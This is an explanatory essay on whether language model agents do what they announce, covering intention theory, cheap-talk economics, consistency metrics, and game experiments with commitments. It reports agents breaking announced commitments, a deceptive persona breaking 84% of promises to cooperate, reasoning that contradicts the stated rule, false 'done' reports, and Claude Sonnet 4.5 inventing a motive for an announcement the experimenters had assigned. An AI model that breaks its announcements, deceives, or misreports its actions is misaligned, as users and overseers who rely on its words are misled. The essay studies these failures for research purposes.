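# Say-do consistency: whether language model agents do what they announce, and whether training them to do so makes them honest

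## What it means for a language model agent to do what it says

Say-do consistency is the agreement between what an agent says it will do and what it then does. The agents here are language models, programs that produce text, which developers have connected to tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment system, or set to play a game. Such an agent often makes statements about its own actions, such as that it will cancel a booking, that it will cooperate in the next round, or that it never gives out passwords. Users, operators and other agents plan around these statements, so acting differently can leave them worse off even when every fact the agent has stated is correct.

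An announcement is an agent's statement about an action it is going to take. The match rate is the share of cases in which the agent takes the action it announced, and it needs some correction before it means much.

### Two outputs of one model

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes the process. The application sends the model the user's message and the tool list. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The application runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues, requesting more tools if needed, until it gives a final answer. Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, such as web search, but even then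 the model only writes the request. An email is therefore sent only when a tool sends it, even if the model has written that it is sending one.

A sample response in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has two blocks. The first is the announcement, a line of text that reads "I'll check the current weather in San Francisco for you." The second is the action, a call to a tool named get_weather with San Francisco and celsius as its inputs. Only the call determines what the application runs. If the call had specified Oakland, the application would have fetched the weather for Oakland, even though the announcement was about San Francisco.

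An agent's announcement and the call that follows will mostly agree, because the same model writes both and the announcement is already in the text from which it produces the call. Agreement is not guaranteed, though, and there is more room for a mismatch when the announcement and the action are further apart. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each round of a game into three steps: the agent writes a private plan, makes a public announcement, and then moves. Each step is a separate output, so the agent can name a different action in each.

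### Five kinds of statement

Agents make several kinds of statements about their future behaviour, and a mismatch between statement and action can mean different things depending on the kind. Suppose an agent manages someone's travel.

"I am going to miss the fare deadline" is a prediction, while "I am going to book the 9:40 train" announces an intention, though the two sentences have the same grammar. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe began from this contrast in *Intention* (1957), but she refused to rest an account of intention on the feeling that we can tell the two apart. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* explains that grammar doesn't distinguish them either, because the same sentence can express a prediction or an intention. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be predicting failure on the evidence that they have not opened a book, or expressing an intention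 to fail, with spiting a parent as the reason.

A promise is an announcement addressed to someone who is meant to rely on it, such as "I'll book the 9:40, so tell your sister to meet you at noon." In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, a classification of the things people do by speaking, the philosopher John Searle argues that the point of a promise is to take on an obligation. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Empty Commitments* that a promise also presupposes that the speaker is able to do the thing. They define promises fairly narrowly, excluding "Let me check that" when the tool call follows at once, which they count as narration, and "I can set reminders", which they count as a statement about ability. But "Let me check that" is still an announcement, and an agent that wrote it and then checked nothing would have failed to do what it said.

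A declared plan is the list of steps an agent writes before it starts a task, such as finding the trains, comparing them with the calendar, booking one and emailing the ticket. The agent may carry out only some of these steps, and sometimes it should depart from the plan. If it planned to book the 9:40 train but then finds a ten o'clock meeting in the calendar, it should drop that train, and a strict comparison of plan and action would lower its score for good judgement.

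The remaining kind is a general self-description, such as "I never book a non-refundable fare without asking" or "I refuse such requests". It predicts how the model would behave in a given kind of situation, and no single action can confirm it. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports an experiment that compared such statements with behaviour. Before each test scenario, a judge scored the agent's professed commitment to following a policy from 1 (none) to 5 (absolute). Every model scored 4 or 5 every time. Under pressure, the agents then broke the policy in 6.2% of baseline runs with the model GLM, 5.5% with DeepSeek and 2.9% with Gemma. These rates are low, but because the professed commitment was always high, an operator could not have used it to pick out the runs that went wrong. A more specific question, such as what the policy required in the scenario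 at hand, might have distinguished those runs, but the experiment did not include one.

### What a speaker can make true

Searle borrows an illustration from Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. The two lists end up identical, but they differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. As Thompson (1998) puts it in *Intention*, the detective mends a mismatch by altering the list, and the shopper mends it by altering the contents of the basket. If both lists say bacon but the man has taken pork chops, the detective can correct his mistake by crossing out the word, while the shopper has to change the meat.

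Announced intentions, promises and declared plans are like a shopper's list, which the shopper's actions are supposed to match. An agent that has written "I am going to book the 9:40" can make the sentence true by booking the 9:40. Claims about the world are like a detective's list, which is supposed to match the facts. If the agent writes "the 9:40 is direct" and the train requires a change, a booking agent can't make the sentence true. Searle groups predictions with statements, so the prediction "I am going to miss the fare deadline" also belongs on the detective's list, even though it is about the agent itself.

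A small change of wording can turn a promise into a report. "I'll set a reminder for nine" is a promise, and it comes true if the agent then calls the reminder tool. "Done, reminder set for nine" is a report, and it is false if the agent has not called the tool. Calling the tool a minute later would repair the harm, but the report would still have been false when the user read it. For this reason, Tang and colleagues judge false reports separately from promises.

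A model's self-descriptions are hard to classify because the wording seldom shows whether they state a policy or describe a habit. If "I refuse such requests" is a policy, the model can follow it the next time such a request arrives. If it describes habits the model acquired in training, it is true or false depending on whether the model has those habits.

An agent can make its announcements and actions match by changing either one. When it makes a claim about the world, such as what a timetable is, it can only change the claim, and it has to find out the facts to get the claim right. An agent could therefore do what it announces every time while being ignorant or careless about everything outside its own conduct. Researchers need to argue for and test the idea that training an agent to do what it announces also improves its reports about the world.

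### Cheap talk

An agent usually loses nothing by making an announcement, and usually nothing binds the agent to carry it out. Economists call such a message cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may still affect what the listener believes. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, formalizes this with a sender who has private information *t* and sends a signal *s*, and a receiver who sees *s* and takes an action *a*. Each player *i* gets a payoff *u<sub>i</sub>*(*t*, *s*, *a*). Talk is cheap when, with *t* and *a* held fixed, *s* doesn't change anyone's payoff, so the signal can affect payoffs only by changing what the receiver does.

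Cheap talk can be believable when the speaker and the listener want the same outcome. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant, Sally, and a firm that has one demanding post and one undemanding one. Sally knows her ability and the firm does not. If her ability is high, the demanding post is worth 2 to her and the other 0; if it is low, the demanding post is worth 0 and the other 1. The firm also wants the post to suit her ability. Sally has no reason to lie, because misleading the firm would hurt her too, so the firm can believe her. But if the demanding post were worth 2 to her even when her ability was low, she would claim high ability whether or not she had it, and the firm would learn nothing from her claim. Sobel states the general rule that if the sender ranks the receiver's possible actions in the same order whatever it knows, cheap talk conveys nothing in equilibrium,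 that is, when neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the case between these extremes, where interests overlap but the sender always prefers a somewhat higher action than the receiver would choose. Precise claims fail because the sender would inflate them and the receiver would discount them, but vague ones can work. Suppose *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action *a* to be as close as possible to *t*, and the sender wants it as close as possible to *t* + *b*, with losses equal to the squared distance. The sender has only two messages, and says "low" when *t* is below some cut-off *c* and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low", the receiver picks the middle of the lower range, *c*/2, and on hearing "high", the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. A sender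 exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the messages, so its favourite action, *c* + *b*, must lie halfway between those two actions, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the receiver's two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender at 0.25 would like 0.35. It could say "high", but 0.65 is farther from 0.35 than 0.15 is, so it tells the truth. Once *b* reaches 1/4, the cut-off falls to zero and even these two messages no longer convey any information. Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibria of this partitioned form exist under much more general conditions, and that under some further assumptions the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences grow more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the existence proof and gave a correct proof of the theorem.

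Shared interests make communication possible but do not guarantee it. There is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender, knowing this, sends uninformative ones. Farrell and Rabin reasonably consider it absurd to expect this of people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other.

Sally's ability is a settled fact, whereas an announcement concerns something the speaker has yet to do. In Farrell and Rabin's example, two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together, and Susan says she is going to a certain restaurant. Her message is self-signaling because she wants Roberto to believe it if and only if it is true. It is also self-committing, meaning that belief in it gives her a reason to make it true. If she thinks Roberto believes her, she wants to go to that restaurant because he will be there. Self-commitment has no counterpart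 for messages about private facts.

A joint project can also be a prisoner's dilemma: each partner gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack, but a slacker with a hard-working partner gets 8 and leaves the partner 5. "I will work hard" then fails both tests. Susan would like Roberto to believe it whatever she plans to do, and she gains by slacking whether or not he believes it. The stag hunt is less clear. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits; if they split, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, but a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits would still like the other to believe it, since he would then get 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk achieves nothing in this game, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that it achieves a good deal.

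In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play ten-round games, with and without a one-sentence message before each move. Averaged over all conditions, messages cut the rate at which agents switched action between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. Switching fell by 43.5 percentage points even in Harmony, a game in which one action gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so knowing the partner's intentions should not help an agent choose a move. Something besides the exchange of information must have reduced switching there, and Lorè and colleagues raise the possibility that text sharpens or anchors a model's choices. Larger models may behave differently from these and from one another. Shi and colleagues tested three frontier models and found that some treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, with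 payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

### Faithful reasoning, truth and good conduct

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, but a match between the stated decision and the action does not show that the reasoning produced both. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5's moves contradicted its explicitly tagged decisions only 0.7% of the time. In one set of runs, models wrote down their estimated chance of winning, the odds on offer, the rule for combining the two, and a decision. In one hand, Haiku gave its chance as 0.42 against a required 0.167, restated a rule under which those numbers mean "raise", and wrote "call". Of 218 decisions that broke a rule Haiku had just stated correctly, 99.5% erred towards caution, which suggests a consistent bias that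 the stated rule does not include. Wang also cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that misleading cues swayed models' answers but went unmentioned in their explanations.

An agent can do what it says and still make false claims about the world. Suppose the travel agent writes, "The hotel is full, so I am going to book the hostel", and then books the hostel, but the hotel actually had forty free rooms. The agent would pass a check that compares its words with its actions, yet the user spends the night in a dormitory because of a false claim that the check doesn't test.

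Consistency is also not the same as good conduct. Searle lists threats alongside promises among the acts that express an intention, and an agent that carries out a threat has done what it said. Suppose an agent writes "I am going to send your medical records to your employer" and then sends them. If it had decided not to send them after writing the sentence, its match rate would have been lower, but the user would have been better off. The announcement still has some value, because a user who reads it in time can cut off the agent's access to the mailbox.

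## How a match between words and actions is measured

To compute a match rate, a researcher pairs each announcement with the action that followed it and counts the pairs that agree. If an agent makes *N* announcements, and *m<sub>i</sub>* and *a<sub>i</sub>* are the *i*-th announcement and the action after it, then

match rate = (number of pairs with *a<sub>i</sub>* = *m<sub>i</sub>*) / *N*

and the mismatch rate is 1 minus this. The formula assumes that each announcement names one of the options the agent then chooses from, such as "cooperate" or "defect" in a game. "I'll look after the hotel" names no single option, and someone has to decide which actions would honour it before anyone can count.

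### What the match rate leaves out

Suppose an agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma announces C (cooperate) and plays C in every round. Its match rate is 1, but its partner learns nothing from the messages, because they never change and the partner can already predict the next move from past ones. A second agent announces C and D (defect) equally often and always plays the opposite. Its match rate is 0, yet a partner who has noticed the pattern can predict every move from the message.

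Mutual information measures how much the announcement helps to predict the action:

*I*(*M*; *A*) = Σ<sub>*m*,*a*</sub> *p*(*m*, *a*) log<sub>2</sub> [ *p*(*m*, *a*) / (*p*(*m*) *p*(*a*)) ]

Here *p*(*m*, *a*) is the share of rounds with both announcement *m* and action *a*, *p*(*m*) is the share with announcement *m*, and *p*(*a*) is the share with action *a*. The result is in bits. One bit is the information a listener gains from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calls this quantity speaker consistency.

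For the agent that always announces and plays C, the sum has a single term, 1 × log<sub>2</sub>[1 / (1 × 1)], which is 0. The agent that always does the opposite announces C and plays D in half the rounds, and announces D and plays C in the other half. Each announcement and each move occurs in half the rounds, so the sum is 2 × ½ × log<sub>2</sub>[½ / (½ × ½)] = log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit. An agent that announces C and D equally often and always does what it announces would also score 1 bit, because the formula ignores what the words mean. A listener who believes the announcements would do well with this agent and badly with the one that does the opposite, so a researcher needs both numbers.

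Messages can predict an agent's actions without matching them. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B play thirty-round prisoner's dilemmas under three hidden personas. They measured the mutual information between each message and the sender's next move, given the moves just played. It was 0.50 bits for the benevolent persona, 0.49 for the neutral one and 0.02 for the deceptive one. The benevolent and neutral agents broke 0% and 1.1% of their commitments to cooperate, and the deceptive agents broke 84%. Tirapongprasert and colleagues treat lying as the case where message and behaviour are uncorrelated, but an agent that always does the opposite of what it announces lies in every round, and its messages can carry a full bit of information about its moves. The deceptive agents' messages were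 uninformative because these agents promised cooperation in most rounds, whether they went on to defect (89%) or cooperate (75%).

High mutual information between messages and actions also doesn't show that agents are communicating. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small neural-network agents on games whose payoffs changed at random, and each agent's messages came to predict its own moves. This happened even when the experimenters replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. In the smallest games, speaker consistency was 0.198 with scrambled messages and 0.202 with real ones. It fell to 0.028 when separate networks produced the messages and moves, so the link came mostly from features the two outputs shared. A language model also produces its announcements and actions with one network, so its messages could predict its actions without having any effect on a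 listener.

The maximum mutual information rises with the number of options, from 1 bit with two to about 2.58 bits with six. To compare across settings, *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures* (2020) divides mutual information by the average entropy of the messages and the actions, where entropy measures how unpredictable each is. For the agent that always says and plays C, both entropies are zero, so the ratio is undefined.

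### Matching by chance

Experimenters sometimes write the announcement for the agent, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* so that every model would face the same opportunities to deviate. Suppose an experimenter draws the announcement at random from *k* options, each with probability 1/*k*, and the agent ignores it. The agent picks option *j* with some probability *q<sub>j</sub>*. Because the draw and the choice are independent, both land on option *j* with probability (1/*k*) × *q<sub>j</sub>*. Adding this up over all the options gives

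P(match) = (1/*k*) × (*q*<sub>1</sub> + … + *q<sub>k</sub>*) = 1/*k*

since the *q*'s sum to 1. The expected mismatch rate is therefore 1 − 1/*k*, whatever the agent's own preferences are. That is 50% with two options and 83.3% with six. A mismatch rate of 60% would be worse than chance in a two-option game and a good deal better than chance in a six-option game, which makes an average over both kinds of game hard to read.

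When the agent writes its own announcements, the match rate expected by chance depends on how often it announces and plays each option. An agent that announces C in 90% of rounds and plays C in 90% of rounds, with no connection between the two, will match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) gives the formula as κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*), where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Unlike mutual information, it is negative when an agent tends to do the opposite of what it says.

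| Agent | Match rate | Chance level | Kappa | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always announces and plays C | 1 | 1 | undefined | 0 bits |
| Announces C and D equally, keeps its word | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Announces C and D equally, does the opposite | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 bit |
| Announces C 90% and plays C 90%, unconnected | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 bits |

In one experiment, correcting for chance reversed the researchers' first reading of their data. *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026) simulated a trading firm in which a manager agent, running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, reviewed two traders and divided capital between them in the same response. The researchers used a list of phrases to label each review as praise or criticism, then checked whether that trader's capital had risen or fallen. Praise came with a rise 129 times and a cut 66 times, while criticism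 came with a cut 24 times and a rise 5 times. The 66 cuts that came with praise, compared with the 5 rises that came with criticism, make the manager appear to praise traders while taking money away from them.

But 195 of the 224 reviews were praise, so many cuts would have come with praise even if tone and capital had been independent. With 90 cuts and 134 rises in capital, the two would then have diverged in (195 × 90 + 29 × 134) / 224² = 42.7% of the reviews. They actually diverged in 71, or 31.7%, so the manager's tone and allocations agreed more often than expected by chance, though only modestly (kappa of about 0.26). Praise is also only a loose announcement of what the manager will do, since a manager can sincerely compliment a trader and still cut the trader's capital. The 224 reviews are also only a fifth of the total, because Zhang and colleagues dropped 819 that had no clear tone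 according to the phrase list and 37 in which the capital did not change.

### Getting the announcement out of the text

A researcher must work out what an agent announced before comparing it with the agent's action, and this step can produce most of the mismatch. Wang's poker study shows this most clearly. Four agents played 200 hands of Texas Hold'em in a simulator, all running the same model but with different instructions, and Wang repeated this with three models. Under one set of instructions, the agent had to think step by step, then write a line tagged DECISION followed by fold, check, call or raise, and then give its action in a machine-readable format.

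Wang compared two ways of finding the stated decision. One searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match, and the other read the tag. For each method, the table gives the mismatch between stated decision and action, and the share of responses in which the method found a decision.

| Model | Mismatch, free text | Decision found | Mismatch, tag | Decision found |
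|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not meaningful | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

Measured by phrase search, Haiku acts against its stated decision in about one choice in four, but measured by tag, it does so in about one in 140. Wang attributes the difference to how models deliberate. An agent that writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" has named two moves, and a phrase search frequently picks the wrong one. DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning in a separate field, which left the phrase search almost no text to search. It also sometimes ended its turn before writing the tag, so its 1.4% mismatch rate covers only 62% of its responses. A mismatch rate means little without the share of responses it covers, because the responses a method can't be used on may differ from the rest.

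The tag is an easy test, though, because the agent wrote it just before the action in the same response. No new card came between the two, no opponent had relied on the stated decision, and the agent had nothing to gain by departing from it. The low mismatch rates show that these models can carry a decision from one line to the next, but they are weak evidence about whether the models would keep a promise made to another player several rounds earlier.

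The step before the decision was much less reliable. In the runs where Haiku wrote out its estimated chance of winning, the odds, a rule and a decision, 1,928 of 2,032 responses were fully readable. Of these, 731 departed from the simulator's reference move, and Wang could trace the cause in 653. In 37.8% of those 653, Haiku had misjudged its chance of winning, in 28.8% the choice was close, and in 33.4% the decision contradicted the rule Haiku had just restated. These contradictions made up 11.3% of all readable decisions, so Haiku's decisions departed from its own rule about sixteen times as often as its moves departed from its decisions. For DeepSeek-Reasoner the figure was 3.1%. In a further run, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut Haiku's rate from 13.9% to 6.8%, so a prompt can prevent some of these contradictions. A check that only compares decision with action would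 have missed all of them.

Vaguely defined things remain difficult to extract even with better software. Young applied three automated classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer, to check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. A phrase search found acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases, the phrase search backed by a panel of three language models found it in 82.6%, and a single model acting as a judge found it in 69.7%. The ranking of models also changed. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve when the phrase search was combined with the panel, and seventh with the single judge. Young traces the disagreement mainly to definitions, since the phrase search counted any mention of the hint while the single judge looked for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer. Promises raise the same problem. If one researcher counted "I'll see what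 I can do about the refund" as a promise and another did not, they would report different match rates for the same agent.

### A "say" score that never varies

Even when extraction works, the statements may be too similar for a useful comparison with actions. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* tested whether an agent stays the same when its operator replaces the underlying model but keeps its persona and memories. Each of the 5,760 runs began with a general question about how the agent would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and every model professed a strong commitment to policy. The agent then chose among options in a workplace scenario, and a second message pushed back against its choice. The experiment recorded a say-do gap whenever the agent scored 4 or 5 for commitment and its final choice broke the policy.

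Every run scored at least 4, even those in which the researchers had removed the persona and memories. The first half of the definition was therefore always met, and the gap equaled the rate of non-compliance. GLM, for example, complied in 93.8% of baseline runs and had a gap of 6.2%. The paper acknowledges this equivalence. An experimenter who skipped the opening question would have found the same gaps. Because the high-commitment label never varies, the mutual information between it and compliance is zero, as it is for the agent that always announces C.

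Gemma and GLM differed by 3.3 percentage points in compliance, but an operator who swapped one for the other and checked only the agent's statements would have noticed no change.

The gaps are also small enough for unreadable responses to matter. The judge, another language model, could not reach a verdict on the final choice in 80 runs, which the researchers excluded. Sixty of these were GLM's, with 13 to 20 in each condition of 480 runs. If all of GLM's excluded baseline runs had broken the policy, its gap would have been about 9% or 10% instead of 6.2%.

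### What a measurer has to state

Papers define "say-do gap" differently. In *CURA* (2026), which monitors agents that operate a computer through its screen, the gap occurs when an agent announces a change of strategy but then repeats one of its previous three actions. Any other action passes, whether or not it is the one the agent intended. The model-transition study uses the same term for a rate that has almost nothing in common with this one, so readers could easily compare the two by mistake.

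The meaning of a match rate depends on who wrote the announcement. An agent that writes its own can raise its rate by announcing only what it was going to do anyway, or by saying as little as possible. Assigning the announcements prevents this and gives a known rate of matches by chance. But an agent's behaviour with assigned commitments may not carry over to commitments it makes itself.

A report also needs to state the rule for extracting the announcement, the share of responses the rule could not handle, and how those responses were treated. It needs to give the same details for the action. Tirapongprasert and colleagues flipped each move their agents chose with a probability of 0.1, to imitate mistakes. An agent that always chose the move it had announced would have a match rate of 1 if the researcher counted chosen moves, and 0.9 on average if they counted the moves that took effect.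 Researchers must also decide whether to count attempted or completed actions when agents use tools. An agent that says it will book a train, calls the booking tool and receives an error has attempted the booking but not completed it.

What happens between the words and the action can also affect how well they match. In Wang's study, almost nothing happened in between. In the games of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, an agent chose its move and then wrote a message, which its partner saw before the next round. The mutual information measure related that message to the sender's next move, which the sender made after seeing what its partner had just done. Some mismatches in such a design will be replies to the partner's last move, so it would be too harsh to count them all as broken announcements.

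Measuring a match also requires a rule for when an agent may change its mind. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, include one in their account of commitment. The basic version is that an agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that it never can. This is easy to score but strict. Suppose a travel agent says it will book the 9:40 train, then finds a ten o'clock meeting in the calendar and drops the booking. Under this rule, it would have failed to keep its commitment, because the meeting did not make the booking impossible.

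A looser standard allows a change of plan if the change was a good one. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) compares an agent's votes with a running estimate of who the hidden enemies are. It separates departures that hurt the agent's side from justified overrides and from strategic moves, such as a werewolf voting against a teammate to avoid suspicion. These categories only partly apply to announcements. A strategic departure may be excellent play, but it is what the person relying on the announcement is worried about, so a measure of say-do consistency should still count it as a mismatch. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) has a judge model decide whether the errors and observations before a change of plan justified it. This handles the calendar case, but it makes the score depend on the judge's opinion.

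In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) models an agent whose plan has broken down and who can either patch it or make a new one. Each action that differs from the old plan carries a penalty for disrupting the people who were relying on it. Suppose a patch changes one booking, while a new plan changes six but is better by 10 units before counting the disruption. The agent should choose the patch if the penalty for each changed booking is more than 2 units, because the patch avoids five changes. Tewari also shows that if making a new plan takes no resources, other people's reliance is the only reason left to keep a worse one.

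On this view, an agent can change its mind about a private list of steps without harm, but the same change can cause problems once it has told someone's sister to be at the station at noon. How serious they are also depends on when she learns of the change. If the agent writes to her about a later train before she leaves home and then books that train, it has broken its first announcement and kept its second, and whoever is measuring consistency has to decide which one counts.

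## Broken announcements in games with known payoffs

When an experimenter sets the payoffs of a game, anyone can work out what an agent gained and what the others lost when it acted against its announcement. Shi and colleagues ran two such experiments on the same six games. The experimenters wrote the announcements in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, and the agents wrote their own in *When Agents Lie*.

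### The Diner's Dilemma

Five diners agree to split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives a diner 10 dollars' worth of enjoyment and costs 8 dollars. A cheap dish gives 5 and costs 2. Each diner's payoff is their own enjoyment minus a fifth of the bill.

If everyone orders the cheap dish, the bill is 10, each diner pays 2, and each gets 5 − 2 = 3. If one diner switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises to 16 and each share to 3.20. The switcher gets 10 − 3.20 = 6.80, and the others get 5 − 3.20 = 1.80.

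| Orders | Payoff of a cheap diner | Payoff of an expensive diner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cheap | 3.00 | – |
| 4 cheap, 1 expensive | 1.80 | 6.80 |
| 1 cheap, 4 expensive | −1.80 | 3.20 |
| 5 expensive | – | 2.00 |

Switching to the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and 6 to the bill, of which the diner pays 1.20. The diner gains 3.80 whatever the others order. The switch costs each of the other four 1.20, or 4.80 together, so the table as a whole loses 1. Diners who care only about their own payoffs all order the expensive dish and get 2 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if nobody ordered it.

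In this game, "I'll order cheap" is cheap talk. A selfish diner has no reason to keep to it, like the partner in Farrell and Rabin's joint project who says "I will work hard".

Two features of the game let a reader infer the agents' orders from the reported payoffs. Everyone pays the same share of the bill, so two diners' payoffs differ by 5 if they order different dishes and are equal if they order the same one. The average payoff at the table is 3 when nobody orders the expensive dish, and it falls by 0.20 with each expensive order.

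### Announcements the models did not write

The one-shot experiment covered nine models, among them OpenAI's GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The groups had three, four or five players. Besides the Diner's Dilemma, two of the games offer two options:

- In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses 5 unless somebody volunteers. If somebody does, volunteers get 0 and the rest get 1.
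- In the El Farol Bar game, going to the bar pays 10 if fewer than half the players go and −5 otherwise. Staying home pays 0.

In the other three games, each player chooses a number from 0 to 5. It sets how many fish they catch from a lake whose fish stock collapses if players take too many, how many tokens they contribute to a shared pool, or how much effort they put into a project whose reward depends on the lowest effort any player puts in.

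For each scenario, the prompt gave a model the rules, told it to maximize its outcome, stated what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, and asked for its actual action with brief reasoning. The other players did not exist, and the model had not made the announcement attributed to it. Shi and colleagues ran each scenario five times and took the most common answer.

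On average, the models acted against the assigned announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, a small Alibaba model, to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Group size made almost no difference.

The study sorts these deviations by who gains, assuming the other players do what they announced. The last column shows how often models made each type of deviation in scenarios where it was possible.

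| Class of deviation | Agent's own payoff | Group's outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | better | no worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | better | worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | no better | better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | no better | no better | 19.3% |

In the Diner's Dilemma, ordering expensive after announcing CHEAP is selfish, and ordering cheap after announcing EXPENSIVE is altruistic. Neither of the other classes can occur. A win-win deviation is possible when three fishers share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The prompt says that the agent announced a catch of 2 and that the others announced 4 each. Catching all ten fish would destroy the lake and leave everyone with nothing. If the agent catches one fish instead of two, the lake survives and all three fishers benefit, but the study still counts the deviation as a lie.

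Some broken announcements classed as sabotaging are gambles. An agent that was the only one to announce it would volunteer may decline in the hope that someone else will. If the others do as they announced, nobody volunteers and everyone loses 5.

These averages also depend on the mix of games. With five diners, the nine models faced 45 scenarios in which the prompt had them announcing CHEAP, and they ordered the expensive meal in 37 of them (82%), more than twice the average rate for selfish deviations.

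### What ignoring the announcement would look like

The natural baseline for the 56.6% rate is the mismatch rate of an agent that ignores its assigned announcement. If the experimenters assign each of *k* options equally often, this baseline is 1 − 1/*k*, as the previous section showed.

The scenario counts in the paper's appendix imply that the options were assigned equally often, though the paper does not state this. With three diners, each model faced six scenarios, because its own two possible announcements were each combined with zero, one or two others announcing the same dish. In the three-player fishing game, each model faced 66 scenarios, from six possible announcements of its own and eleven possible totals for the other two players. The counts for the remaining games break down in the same way. Another appendix table lists different totals, but the reported mismatch rates fit the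 counts given here, since every rate in the three-player, two-option games is a multiple of one sixth.

An agent that ignored its announcements would therefore have a mismatch rate of 50% in three of the games and 83.3% in the other three, for an average of 66.7%. The models' mean is ten percentage points lower, so overall the assigned announcements made the models somewhat more likely to choose the announced action.

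GPT-5-mini's average rate of broken announcements was exactly 66.7% at every group size, with 50% in each two-option game and 83% in each six-option game. A model that considers only the others' announcements would produce these figures, because it would make the same choice whatever its own announcement was, and that choice would match exactly one of its possible announcements. In the three-player El Farol game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-30B chose the opposite of their assigned announcement every time, so the announcement did influence their choices.

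The Diner's Dilemma shows that the mismatch rate reveals little about how a model acts. With five diners, GPT-5 ordered the expensive meal in all ten scenarios and had a mismatch rate of 50%. Llama 3.3 70B was more generous, ordering the cheap meal in nine of the ten, but its rate was 60%, so by the study's measure it lied more often.

The models' explanations also suggest that they often disregarded the announcement. A judge model, GPT-5.1, rated the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations on a five-point scale of awareness. About half got the lowest score, which means the reasoning did not mention the announcement. The share was 83% for GPT-5-mini and 19% for Qwen3-235B. Shi and colleagues conclude that most deviations look more like unreflective payoff maximization than deliberate deception. That seems right, although a model asked for brief reasoning may leave out things it considered.

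"Lie" is the wrong word for these deviations, because lying means telling somebody something you believe to be false. The experimenters wrote the announcement, nobody heard it, and the model first saw it in the same prompt that asked for its move. The experiment measured whether a stated past commitment restrains a model that is told to maximize its payoff and faces no penalty for deviating. This matters because agents in deployment often inherit commitments from an earlier session or another agent. Shi and colleagues also argue that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own, but an agent can choose its own announcements to suit its plans.

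One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations raises a different problem, because the model made up a motive for an announcement that the experimenters chose. Their prompt included an announcement from the model that it would catch zero fish. The model then caught five and wrote in its reasoning, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more".

### A private plan, an announcement and a move

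In *When Agents Lie*, five agents play together for ten rounds. At the start of each round, each agent is prompted to maximize its outcome and to write a private plan covering what action it plans to take, what it will say in public and how it will react to the others. The agents then make their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. After all five announcements, each agent privately chooses its action. The agents then see what everyone did and give each other trust scores from 1 to 5, which appear in the next round's planning prompt.

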